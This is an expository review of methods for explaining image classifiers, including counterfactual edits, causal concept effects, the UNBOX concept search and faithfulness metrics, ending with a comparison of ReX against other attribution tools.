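*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) introduces DiDAE, a method that edits images without using gradients. DiDAE uses a general-purpose image model such as CLIP to turn a picture into a list of numbers, and fits a weighted sum of those numbers to the classifier's outputs. It then shifts the numbers along a chosen direction until the weighted sum changes sign, and a diffusion model turns the result back into a picture. DiDAE generated up to 64 images a second, while SCE needed about 50 seconds for one. But on a classifier for blond hair, only 42% of DiDAE's edits changed both the classifier's label and the label given by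 a second network trained to imitate it, compared with 92% for SCE.

LeapFactual, a 2025 method that Sevellec and colleagues describe, also works with queries. It moves a compressed version of the image towards random noise, conditioned on the current class, then back, conditioned on the target class. It queries the classifier after each round trip.

| Method | What it takes from the classifier | Are queries enough? |
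|---|---|---|
| TIME | Labels for training images and for each result | Yes |
| LeapFactual | Output after each leap | Yes |
| DiDAE | Outputs, to fit a weighted sum | Yes |
| SCE, SCE-LITE-HQ | Outputs, to train an imitation | In principle |
| CounterFlow | Labels, and gradients during training | No |
| DiME, ACE, FastDiME, MaskDiME, FiRe | Gradients for each edit | No |
| Mirror-CFE | Features, final-layer weights and gradients | No |
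| C-VCE | Its own built-in classifier and gradients | No |

All the methods that work with queries also need a suitable collection of images or a trained generator, and usually both.

### What makes a good counterfactual image?

Bender and colleagues argue that earlier work paid too much attention to image quality and to keeping edits small. They take three broader aims from a 1993 paper on explaining expert systems: fidelity, understandability and sufficiency. Sufficiency here means giving the user enough information to act on, and has nothing to do with sufficient pixel sets. They first record the flip rate, which is the share of attempts that change the label, and then score the successful edits:

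- Fidelity has two measures. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful edits that also change the label of a second network, trained from a new random start to imitate the classifier. The dominant rate is for datasets with two competing features. It divides how often the edits change the dominant feature by how often that feature really does dominate.
- Understandability means that few features change. Another network rates both images on attributes such as hair colour. The sparsity score is 1 minus the average change in the other attributes divided by the largest change.
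- Sufficiency means that two edits of the same image show different things. The diversity score is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their attribute changes, so it is 0 if both edits change the attributes in the same direction.

If an edit changes one attribute by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, its sparsity is 1. If each of the others also changes by 0.5, its sparsity is 0.5.

Bender and colleagues also simulate a user who knows the classifier's flaw, corrects the labels of misleading edits and retrains the classifier on those edits. They measure the gain as the share of the classifier's errors that the retraining removes.

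In one of their tests, they added a copyright tag to photographs of faces so that it tended to appear with one answer to "is this person smiling?". A classifier trained on these photographs learned to rely on the tag. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Sparsity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 29.3 | 1.8 |
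| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 72.5 | 30.9 |

DiME changed the label in most cases, but only about one in eight of those changes carried over to the second network. DiME would have looked nearly as good as SCE by flip rate alone. The gap was much smaller on smile photographs without the tag, where ACE had the highest non-adversarial rate, at 98%.

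The non-adversarial rate somewhat favours SCE, because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the test uses another. It is also an uncertain measure of faithfulness. Noise made for one network often changes the output of others, so an edit can pass the test without being meaningful. And if the classifier has a quirk that the imitation fails to learn, an edit that exposes the quirk will count as adversarial, even though an auditor would want to see it.

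The scores can also vary widely between experiments. On synthetic pictures of squares, SCE changed both the classifier's label and the imitation's in about 96% of attempts in Bender and colleagues' test, but in only 36% in Bender and Morik's. The classifiers in the two papers may have been trained differently, but someone choosing a method for a new classifier could not safely rely on either figure.

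*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes three conditions that the non-adversarial rate is meant to stand in for. A faithful counterfactual should be a realistic image, very similar realistic images should also get the new label, and the edit should move the image in the most direct direction across the classifier's boundary. Nobody can check these conditions directly for large images. The rate is mostly evidence about whether the new label is stable, and only weak evidence about the direction of the edit. Even a direct edit may not be faithful, because adversarial noise can also take a direct route across the boundary.

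### Does the edit reflect the classifier or the generator?

Kelly and colleagues object that using a generator to explain a classifier means explaining one black box with another. If an edited scan shows a larger dark area, the reason may be that the classifier responds to dark areas, or that the generator learned that diseased scans usually have them. Chowdhury and colleagues similarly criticize methods that rely on outside generators, although their own method also trains a generator.

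An experiment by Oueslati and colleagues shows how strong this influence can be. They tried to add beards to photographs of women, a combination that is rare in the training data, using two methods. With an older diffusion method, a separate classifier detected a beard in 75% of cases, though the images often had visible artefacts. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% of cases and otherwise left the faces largely unchanged. Oueslati and colleagues present this as a sign that C-VCE's edits stay consistent with the data. It is a limitation for an audit, because a user could not find out how a classifier responds to a bearded woman if the generator does not produce one.

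The generator can also make changes that don't affect the classifier's output. When Oueslati and colleagues used C-VCE to make a face male, it removed make-up but kept long hair, because the training photographs included men with long hair. The edit reflects which features occur together in those photographs, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on make-up and not hair.

The main reply is that people learn little from unrealistic edits. Bender and colleagues tested this by removing the generator from SCE on the square pictures. The flip rate fell from 100% to 48.5%, and the share of successful edits that were non-adversarial fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. But they also write that a poor-quality image that correctly shows which features a classifier uses is arguably more valuable than a beautiful one that does not.

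Generators can reveal real flaws in a classifier. Bender and colleagues found that a classifier's label changed from "blond" to "not blond" when SCE darkened a person's hair, but also when SCE added a beard. The generator may have added the beard because of what it learned from faces, but the label still changed, which suggests that the classifier had linked hair colour to sex.

Someone with query access can partly separate the two influences by restoring parts of the edited image to their original pixels and querying the classifier after each change. If the classifier still gives the new label after the original make-up is restored, the change in make-up was unnecessary. This method removes changes that came only from the generator, but it cannot recover changes that the generator never produced.

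### Edits without a generator

Kelly and colleagues avoid the problem by building counterfactual images from pixel values that the classifier has already responded to in other images. They start with a reference collection of scans that the classifier labels as diseased. For each scan, they use ReX to compute either a sufficient pixel set or a complete one, which is a sufficient set whose removal also changes the label. They compute these sets once and store them.

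To explain why a new scan came back as healthy, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find the diseased scan in the collection that is closest to the new one, measured by squared differences between pixels.
2. Look up that scan's stored pixel set. Take the values of its pixels, remove duplicates and sort the rest into a list.
3. Find the middle of the pixel set and place a small rectangle at the same position in the new scan. A doctor can choose another position instead.
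4. Move every pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value in the list, and query the classifier.
5. If the label stays the same, take a larger step. If the image gets too far from the original, start again with a larger rectangle.
6. When the label changes, smooth the edges of the edited area and return the image. If every rectangle fails, return nothing.

The algorithm needs only the classifier's label, which is the most limited form of query access. Kelly and colleagues call it deterministic, which is true once the stored pixel sets exist. But ReX computes those sets from random starting points, so rebuilding the collection could give somewhat different edits. The algorithm as printed also does not query the classifier again after smoothing the image, although smoothing could in principle undo the change of label. In the paper's experiments, an edit counted as a success only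 if the classifier gave it a new label.

They say that every change can be traced to evidence the classifier used, but this is true only of the pixel values, because the algorithm discards their arrangement. ReX found pixels that were enough for "diseased" when arranged in a particular pattern, and the edit keeps only their brightness or colour. The edit's position comes from another patient's scan unless a doctor chooses it. The edit therefore shows that a change at that spot is enough to alter the label, but not that the spot is especially important to the classifier in this patient.

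Kelly and colleagues tested the method on two existing classifiers. One detected tumours in brain scans from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. The other distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions in 1,250 photographs. They tried to explain every image that the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not, which came to 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. The brain scans are slices, with 20 to 88 from each patient, so they represent far fewer than 560 people.

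An edit succeeded if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. Two of the distances they used were LPIPS, which compares images through the features of a neural network and roughly follows human judgement, and one based on SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small areas. Lower values mean more similar images. The version that used complete sets did best at short distances:

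| Images | Edits that succeeded | LPIPS limit | SSIM-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 85% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Skin lesions | 67% | 0.48 | 0.21 |

The method did worse on skin lesions even though their LPIPS limit was almost twice as high. A third of the skin images had no successful edit within that limit.

For comparison, Kelly and colleagues trained two generators made for medical images, using their default settings. GANterfactual is a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. It changed the label of most brain scans, but by two simple pixel distances, every edited scan was at least as far from its original as 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. MoPaDi, a diffusion model, also changed the labels of brain scans, but with much larger edits than the new method.

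On the skin images, the order reversed at looser distance limits, and both generators succeeded more often than Kelly and colleagues' method. So did a crude version that pasted in the complete set from the nearest malignant image. Kelly and colleagues reply that any classifier will change its label if the image changes enough, and that large edits explain little. In some of their examples, the crude version replaced the entire lesion, which supports their reply.

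Kelly and colleagues also compared the edited images with each other. GANterfactual's edited images were much more alike than the originals, which suggests that it had learned to make nearly the same picture whatever the input. The researchers call this a shortcut in the generator, but add that shortcuts in the classifier may have made it worse. If so, the repeated picture contained useful information about the classifier. The images edited by their own method stayed as varied as the originals, as one would expect from small edits.

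The comparison favours Kelly and colleagues' method in one respect, because the main test measures how small the edits are and the method stops at the first small edit that works. Nobody tested whether the edits also change the label of a second network, so some may be closer to adversarial examples than to meaningful changes. Kelly and colleagues would not count that as a failure, because they want the method to expose changes that produce the label "diseased" but look nothing like a disease.

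A more important omission is a version using values from random pixels of the diseased scan. Complete sets did better than sufficient ones at short distances, so the choice of values matters somewhat. But tumours often look light on brain scans, and brightening a patch with any light values might have worked almost as well. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the causal analysis contributes.

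The method also depends on its reference collection. If the collection lacks a certain kind of tumour or scanner, the list may not include the values the classifier would respond to. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a generator needs far more data because it has to learn what whole images look like. They leave it to future work to test whether clinicians find the edited scans useful for checking a classifier.

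## Can the cause be a feature such as colour, rather than a set of pixels?

A sufficient pixel set shows where the evidence for a label lies, but not whether the classifier used the shape, colour or texture there, because masking a pixel removes all three. For example, a ladybug's wing case is round, red and spotted, and the sufficient set might be the same whichever of these the classifier needed. If any light patch would have changed a scan's label from "healthy" to "diseased", the classifier was responding to brightness, which a list of pixels describes poorly.

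Heat maps also do not show which feature of a region, such as its colour, influenced the classifier. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, made Grad-CAM maps for two faces that a classifier had labelled "young". The maps highlighted the man's chin and the area around the woman's eyes, but did not show what made a chin or an eye look young.

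Colour is the easiest feature to test, because software can remove it from an image and leave the outlines in place. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) converted photographs to greyscale, smoothed textures with a filter that largely preserves edges, and broke up shapes by cutting each photograph into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They measured how much of its accuracy a classifier kept after each change. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 92% without colour, 80% with smoother textures and 28% with shuffled pieces. Colour mattered more to networks they trained on medical images, and texture to those they trained on aerial and satellite images.

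### The causal concept effect

Accuracy over a whole collection does not show how far a feature pushes the output towards a particular class. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure that does. Their "concept" can be anything a person can name in an image, such as a car, blonde hair or night-time. If f(I) is the classifier's output for image I, and C is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, the causal concept effect is:

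CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

E is the average over images. do(C = 1) means adding the concept to every image while leaving all other concepts unchanged, rather than selecting the images that already contain it.

The difference matters because concepts, unlike the pixels in a file, tend to occur together. Many street photographs show both cars and bicycles. A classifier that ignores cars will still return "bicycle" more often for images with cars, because those images are more likely to contain bicycles. This confounding makes a concept look influential when it only accompanies the real cause.

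Suppose that a classifier sorts pictures of a single bar into "horizontal" and "vertical". It returns 1 for every horizontal bar and 0 for every vertical one, and ignores colour. The test set has 100 bars of each kind:

| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal bars (output 1) | 60 | 40 |
| Vertical bars (output 0) | 40 | 60 |
| Average output | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Comparing the red bars with the green bars gives a difference of 0.2 in average output, so redness appears to count in favour of "horizontal". Painting all 200 bars red gives an average output of 0.5, because half of them are horizontal. Painting them all green also gives 0.5, so the causal concept effect of redness is 0.

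### Measured effects and estimates

Goyal and colleagues trained real networks on bars like these and found almost the same numbers. When 60% of the bars in one class and 40% in the other were red, the plain comparison gave 0.21 and the true effect was 0.00. They could measure the true effect because they had drawn the bars and could recolour each one. They could do the same with photographs of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object.

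For ordinary photographs they needed a generator. They trained one that builds an image from a class, a concept and a code for everything else, and used it in two ways. One estimate compares pairs of generated images that share a code and a class but differ in the concept. The other extracts the code from a real image, regenerates the image with the concept reversed, and compares the result with the original. The first column below gives the concept's share of images in each of the two classes:

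| Concept and its share in each class | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited real images | Plain comparison | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red bar, 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Red bar, 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red bar, 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Pasted object, 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object, 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
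| Blonde hair, 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair, 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The "true" effects for blonde hair are themselves estimates, from a second generator that is good at changing hair colour.

The plain comparison is too high in every row, and it is almost the same whether or not the classifier uses the concept. If the two classes are the same size, a classifier that ignored colour would score 0.98 in the second row and 0.64 in the third. The networks that Goyal and colleagues trained scored 1.00 and 0.69, although colour had a large effect on both.

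TCAV, an older method that needs access to the network's internal layers, also gives high scores throughout. But its score is the share of images for which moving the network's internal activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. A tiny rise counts as much as a large one, so a score of 0.76 does not mean that the concept has an effect of 0.76, and comparing the score with the true effect makes TCAV look worse than it should.

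Editing real images worked well for hair but badly for bars. In the third row, the estimated effect was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39, so an auditor would have concluded that colour hardly mattered. This may be because the code extracted from a red bar still contained some information about its colour, so the edited bar did not turn fully green.

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for such failures. The effect of the class itself should be large, and the effect of a meaningless random concept should be near zero. On a set of coloured digits, where the largest possible score was 0.2, the class had an effect of 0.152 and the random concept had an effect of 0.003. They report these checks only for the digits, where both estimates of colour's effect were already within 0.005 of the true value. They also warn that an estimate can pass the checks and still be wrong.

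Their formula for concepts with more than two values contains a small error. It adds up the outputs for N − 1 values but divides by N, so it would give a nonzero effect even for a classifier whose output doesn't depend on the concept.

### Holding everything else fixed

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts exclude each other, as baldness and grey hair do. It can also fail because a generator has learned which objects tend to appear together, and adds a car when prompted for a bicycle.

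In a well-known experiment, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the surface of a chair, and found that networks usually classified the image by its texture. Burgert and colleagues object that the added "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that it covered the background as well as the object. A network that chose "chair" might have been responding to any of these. Their own edits isolate features better, but not completely. By their measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture and removed about a fifth of the shape.

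Removing a whole object is easier than altering one of its features. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to name the objects in an image and a second model to outline each one. A third model fills the outlined area with plausible background, and the object's score is the resulting fall in the classifier's confidence. The method only needs to query the classifier. On a ResNet50, removing the most influential object in each image lowered the confidence by 94% on average.

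Like masking, though, removal takes away shape, colour and texture together. According to a summary of the results for a class of parrots, the classifier relies on "parrot", "tropical bird" and "plumage" much more than on the beak or the eye. But removing the parrot also removes its beak and eye, so the ranking may reflect how much of the bird each word covers. Russo and colleagues argue that the filled-in areas did not distort the results, because the edited images as a group closely resembled the originals. That resemblance does not show that any particular edit removed only its target.

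Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for minimal sets of concepts that are sufficient or necessary for a label. For some pictures of ships, the label stayed "ship" when they erased every concept on their list except "harbour". They erase concepts from the network's internal layers, so their method needs access to those layers as well as the ability to query the network. They acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter others.

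When one feature changes, it is sometimes unclear whether the others should stay fixed. Bjøru and colleagues added make-up to photographs of young women whom a classifier had labelled "not attractive". If only the make-up changed, the label changed with a probability of 0.353. If the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows could change too, as it might with real make-up, the probability was 0.410. Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. The second also depends on an assumed map of which features affect which, built partly with a language model, and such maps can be wrong. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced a learned map with a verified one in a system for explaining facial emotions. This raised agreement with the muscle movements actually present from 0.24 to 0.59 (*Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*).

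### Average effects and single images

The causal concept effect is an average, so it can hide effects that cancel out. If eyeglasses raise a classifier's confidence in "woman" by 0.3 for half of the faces and lower it by 0.3 for the other half, their average effect is zero, even though they change its confidence for every face.

Even when the effects all point the same way, their size can vary greatly. Bjøru and colleagues used a generator to add grey hair to images of 1,505 people whom a classifier had labelled "young". The label changed to "old" for 32% of them overall, 58% of the men and 18% of the women. They caution that the generator made poorer pictures of grey hair, which may have contributed to the changes. The overall figure of 32% does little to explain why one particular woman was labelled "young".

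The effect on a single image is the difference between the classifier's outputs for that image and for its edited version. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for language models, applies the same idea to texts and calls it the "individual causal concept effect". In an example from Goyal and colleagues, removing the eyeglasses from one face lowered the confidence in "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. In another, with a different face and classifier, the effect was 0.02. The effects differ at least partly because the first classifier learned from photographs in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses, and the second from a much more balanced set.

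Flaws in the edit are also a bigger problem when measuring the effect in a single image. Random flaws may partly cancel over thousands of images, but in one image the effect of removing the glasses cannot be separated from the effect of a smudge left in their place.

### UNBOX: searching for a description

All these measures require someone to name the concept first. An auditor who never thinks of water will not test whether a classifier for snorkels relies on it. UNBOX, the method that Carnemolla and colleagues published in March 2026, searches for candidates with queries alone. An earlier method, from Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, did something similar but needed gradients. For a chosen class, UNBOX works as follows:

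1. Generate an image from a description, at first "a picture of a random object", and query the classifier for its confidence in the class.
2. If the confidence is at least 1%, save the description. Generate an image from each of its meaningful words alone, query the classifier on these too, and keep the five best words found so far.
3. Compare the confidence with a running average of earlier rounds and turn the result into a written instruction. If the confidence is rising but still very low, for example, the instruction is to change the subject and setting drastically.
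4. Have one language model write a critique of the description, using the instruction, the best words and the last ten rounds. Have another rewrite the description in at most 20 words.
5. Repeat up to 1,000 times, or until ten images in a row get the right label. Return the best words.

One round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics cards, so a full search can take more than four hours for a single class.

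Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on 30 ImageNet classes, with a ResNet50 and a ViT, a network of a different design. They compared the five words for each class with the class's name, with keywords from captions of its training images, and with validation images. Random words scored 0.03, or one in 30, which suggests that the scores are the share of classes that the words matched correctly. CLIPDissect and WWW, two of the methods they used for comparison, need both the network's internals and a set of images. In each cell, the first score is for the ResNet50 and the second for the ViT:

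| Method | Class name | Training captions | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNBOX | 0.64, 0.49 | 0.63, 0.45 | 0.56, 0.43 |
| DEXTER | 0.47, 0.34 | 0.49, 0.34 | 0.42, 0.36 |
| CLIPDissect | 0.77, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.36 |
| WWW | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.43, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.63 |

These are good results for a method that uses only confidences, but they do not measure faithfulness. For the snorkel class, the ResNet50 often responded to water, waves and sea animals, even with no snorkel in the image. For the space bar class, the ViT responded to scenes of typing, whether or not the key was visible. A faithful description of either behaviour would match the class name poorly, and Carnemolla and colleagues accept that a low score may reflect a bias in the classifier instead of a fault in UNBOX.

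Their test on Waterbirds is more informative. This dataset places birds on land or water backgrounds, so a classifier can learn to rely on the background. Carnemolla and colleagues started the search from "a picture of a bird" and had another model describe the images with high confidence. They used these descriptions, which included "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds, to group the training images, then retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% with ordinary training and 89.9% when the true groups were known. The descriptions were therefore relevant to the classifier's errors, but the retraining required the training images, which an outside auditor would not have.

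### Is an UNBOX description a causal claim?

Each UNBOX query is an intervention, since the program chooses the image and records the output. It supports the narrow causal claim that this generated image is enough to produce this confidence. The evidence that the concept named in the description caused the confidence is weaker, because a new description leads to a new picture, in which the subject, colours and background may all differ. If "snow" scores well for the dog sled class, the generator may have drawn huskies in the snow, and the huskies may account for the score. UNBOX has no pair of images that differ only in the snow, so it cannot estimate a causal concept effect.

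The snorkel result also shows only that water can be enough to produce the label, not that it is necessary. Russo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on UNBOX, call earlier methods of this kind, including DEXTER, "descriptive rather than causally validated". That description also fits UNBOX, so its words are best treated as hypotheses. An auditor could test "water" by editing it out of real photographs of snorkels and comparing the classifier's outputs for the original and edited versions.

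UNBOX is also least reliable for features such as colour and texture. Carnemolla and colleagues report that it struggled with the howler monkey class, where many training images show dense foliage with subtle patterns that are hard to put into words. Changes to the description barely affected the classifier's confidence, so the search had little to guide it. The classifier may still depend on a colour even if none appears among the five words.

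## How is the faithfulness of a short explanation scored?

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by showing or hiding the pixels that an explanation picks out, querying the classifier again and recording how much its confidence changes. The tests that matched UNBOX's words to class names did not measure faithfulness.

### Formulas

Let s(x) be the classifier's confidence in the label it gave the original image x. The class stays fixed throughout, even if another class overtakes it in an altered image. Let R be the set of pixels in the explanation. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two scores for short explanations of text classifiers. With pixels in place of words, they are:

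- Sufficiency gap: s(x) − s(R alone). A low value means that the pixels in R restore most of the confidence by themselves.
- Comprehensiveness: s(x) − s(x without R). A high value means that the confidence falls when those pixels are masked.

DeYoung and colleagues call the sufficiency gap "sufficiency", which is confusing because a high value means the set is not sufficient. If both tests use the same masking value, a set's sufficiency gap equals the comprehensiveness of all the other pixels, since both tests mask those pixels.

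A sufficient pixel set can have a large sufficiency gap, because it only has to preserve the label, not the classifier's confidence. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, the gap was 0.56 for the sufficient set and −0.157 for the larger δ-complete set, on which the classifier was more confident than on the whole photograph. Under this formula, a set that exceeds the original confidence scores better than one that matches it.

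Both formulas need only a set of pixels, so they ignore the scores in a heat map. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests the scores themselves:

Infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Here, I is a change subtracted from the image, φ lists the map's score for each pixel, and E is the average over many such changes. The product φ·I multiplies each pixel's score by the change in that pixel and adds up the results, which gives the fall in confidence that the map predicts. The actual fall is s(x) − s(x − I). An infidelity of zero means that the predicted and actual falls are equal for every change.

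Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, also introduced insertion and deletion curves, which test a whole ranking of pixels. For insertion, one starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, beginning with the highest-ranked. For deletion, one starts from the full image and sets pixels to zero in the same order. If Sₖ is the set of the k highest-ranked pixels and d is the number of pixels in the image, the areas under the two curves are:

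Insertion area = (1/d) × the sum of s(Sₖ alone) for k from 1 to d

Deletion area = (1/d) × the sum of s(x without Sₖ) for k from 1 to d

A high insertion area and a low deletion area count as good. Computing every point on one curve would take 50,176 queries for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so programs usually add pixels in batches. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove a bound on the error from computing only a random selection of points. By that bound, 185 points are enough to estimate the area to within 0.1 with 95% probability. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the masking value can change which method scores best.

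### How two scores can reverse a ranking

Suppose the classifier's confidence in "bus" is 0.90 for the whole image. It is 0.80 for region C alone and 0.30 for region A alone. Masking only C leaves 0.85, and masking only A leaves 0.75. The scores for two possible explanations are then:

| Explanation | Confidence alone | Confidence without it | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
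|---|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| {A} | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

{C} is the better explanation by the sufficiency gap because C restores most of the confidence by itself, although A and B can largely replace it when it is removed. {A} is the better explanation by comprehensiveness because the classifier is noticeably less confident without A, even though A restores little of the confidence by itself.

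Insertion and deletion conflict in the same way. When regions are revealed or masked one at a time, the rankings C, A, B, D and A, C, B, D show the classifier the same images at every step except the first, which has a weight of one quarter in each area. Putting C first makes the insertion area 0.125 higher, which is better, because the classifier's score at that step is 0.80 instead of 0.30. Putting A first makes the deletion area 0.025 lower, which is also better, because the score is 0.75 instead of 0.85.

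Infidelity depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the only changes tested are masking A and masking C, equally often. A map that gives A 0.15 and C 0.05 matches both falls in confidence exactly, so its infidelity is 0. Responsibility gives A 1/2 and C 1, so its infidelity is 0.51. But responsibility is not meant to predict lost confidence, so its high infidelity reflects a poor choice of test more than an error in the map.

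### Overlap with a human outline

Some scores compare the explanation with an outline that a person drew around the object, so they need no further queries to the classifier. Intersection over union is the area that the explanation and the outlined region share, divided by their combined area. Another score is the fraction of the explanation that lies inside the outline. The pointing game checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel is inside it.

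These overlap scores all measure plausibility, because the outline reflects what a person thinks should matter. DeYoung and colleagues and *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) both point out that such scores do not show whether the model relied on the highlighted parts. Overlap is evidence of faithfulness only when there is independent reason to think the classifier uses the object.

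### What does an explanation claim?

The reversal in the bus example doesn't depend on a classifier that behaves oddly. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, construct a model with four features in which adding a feature never lowers the output. The output is 20 when all four are present. They then score three heat maps of it, using each map's two highest-ranked features as the selected set:

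| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Selected set | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency gap (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each criterion has a different winner. To find out why, Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to try, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Some criteria, such as infidelity, test whether a map's scores match the changes in output. Others, such as comprehensiveness, test whether the output depends on the selected features. The sufficiency gap and the insertion area test whether the selected features support the output by themselves.

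Shanklin and colleagues argue that these criteria share one idea of faithfulness, which is that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour. But this idea is incomplete because a set of pixels can be read in more than one way. It can mean that the label depends on these pixels or that these pixels are enough for the label, and each reading calls for a different test. The criteria disagree because they test different claims, so more precise measurement would not remove the disagreement.

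This is convincing for the eight criteria, but part of the conclusion follows easily from the choice of criteria. The common form admits only criteria that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. It excludes the view that a faithful explanation must match how the model computes its prediction, which is roughly what Lobet and Chiaromonte require. That view differs on what faithfulness is, rather than on how to fill in the details. Shanklin and colleagues mention such rival views and limit their conclusion to the kinds of measure they studied.

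They propose justifying the choice of criterion by the question the explanation answers, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves. Their test case is the notice that lenders in the United States must send to rejected applicants, giving the main reasons for the rejection. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by Shapley values, computed by comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile. The notice's purpose is to show applicants where they fell short, so the profile should be close to the approval threshold.

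The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act jointly. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each joint factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one.

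By the same reasoning, it is better to match the test of an image explanation to the claim being tested. ReX's sets are meant only to be enough for the label on a particular background, so a sufficiency test suits them. Someone who suspects that a classifier depends on a copyright tag has to mask the tag, because a good sufficiency gap for some other set of pixels would not show whether it does.

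### ReX and eight other tools

In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and three other tools that need more than queries to the classifier. These three are GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients; NoiseTunnel, which smooths the maps of Integrated Gradients by adding noise to the image; and LRP, which passes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer.

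They used default settings on photographs from ImageNet, Pascal VOC and ECSSD, and on "Photobombing", a collection they made by pasting patches onto ImageNet photographs in places where the patch did not change the label. The classifiers were two convolutional networks, a ResNet50 and the more recent ConvNeXt, and a ViT, which is not convolutional. They ran LRP only on the ResNet50.

Most of these tools return a ranking of pixels and not a short explanation. Chockler and colleagues therefore applied ReX's last step to every ranking, revealing pixels from the top until the label returned. The size of an explanation is the share of the image revealed at that point. They computed the insertion and deletion areas from the whole ranking, then divided them by the confidence for the original image. Each cell below gives the average size and then the insertion area for the ImageNet photographs:

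| Tool | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3%, 1.11 | 2.9%, 0.88 | 16.9%, 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9%, 1.01 | 3.4%, 0.86 | 62.8%, 0.29 |
| LIME | 6.5%, 0.99 | 4.9%, 0.82 | 22.5%, 0.73 |
| RISE | 10.3%, 0.89 | 6.2%, 0.81 | 33.6%, 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6%, 0.53 | 34.1%, 0.50 | 47.1%, 0.48 |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9%, 0.25 | 43.6%, 0.40 | 54.8%, 0.35 |

ReX's explanations were the smallest on average in all 12 combinations of network and collection. ReX also had the highest insertion area in seven of them. LIME's was highest in the other five: all four collections with the ViT, and the "Photobombing" images with the ConvNeXt.

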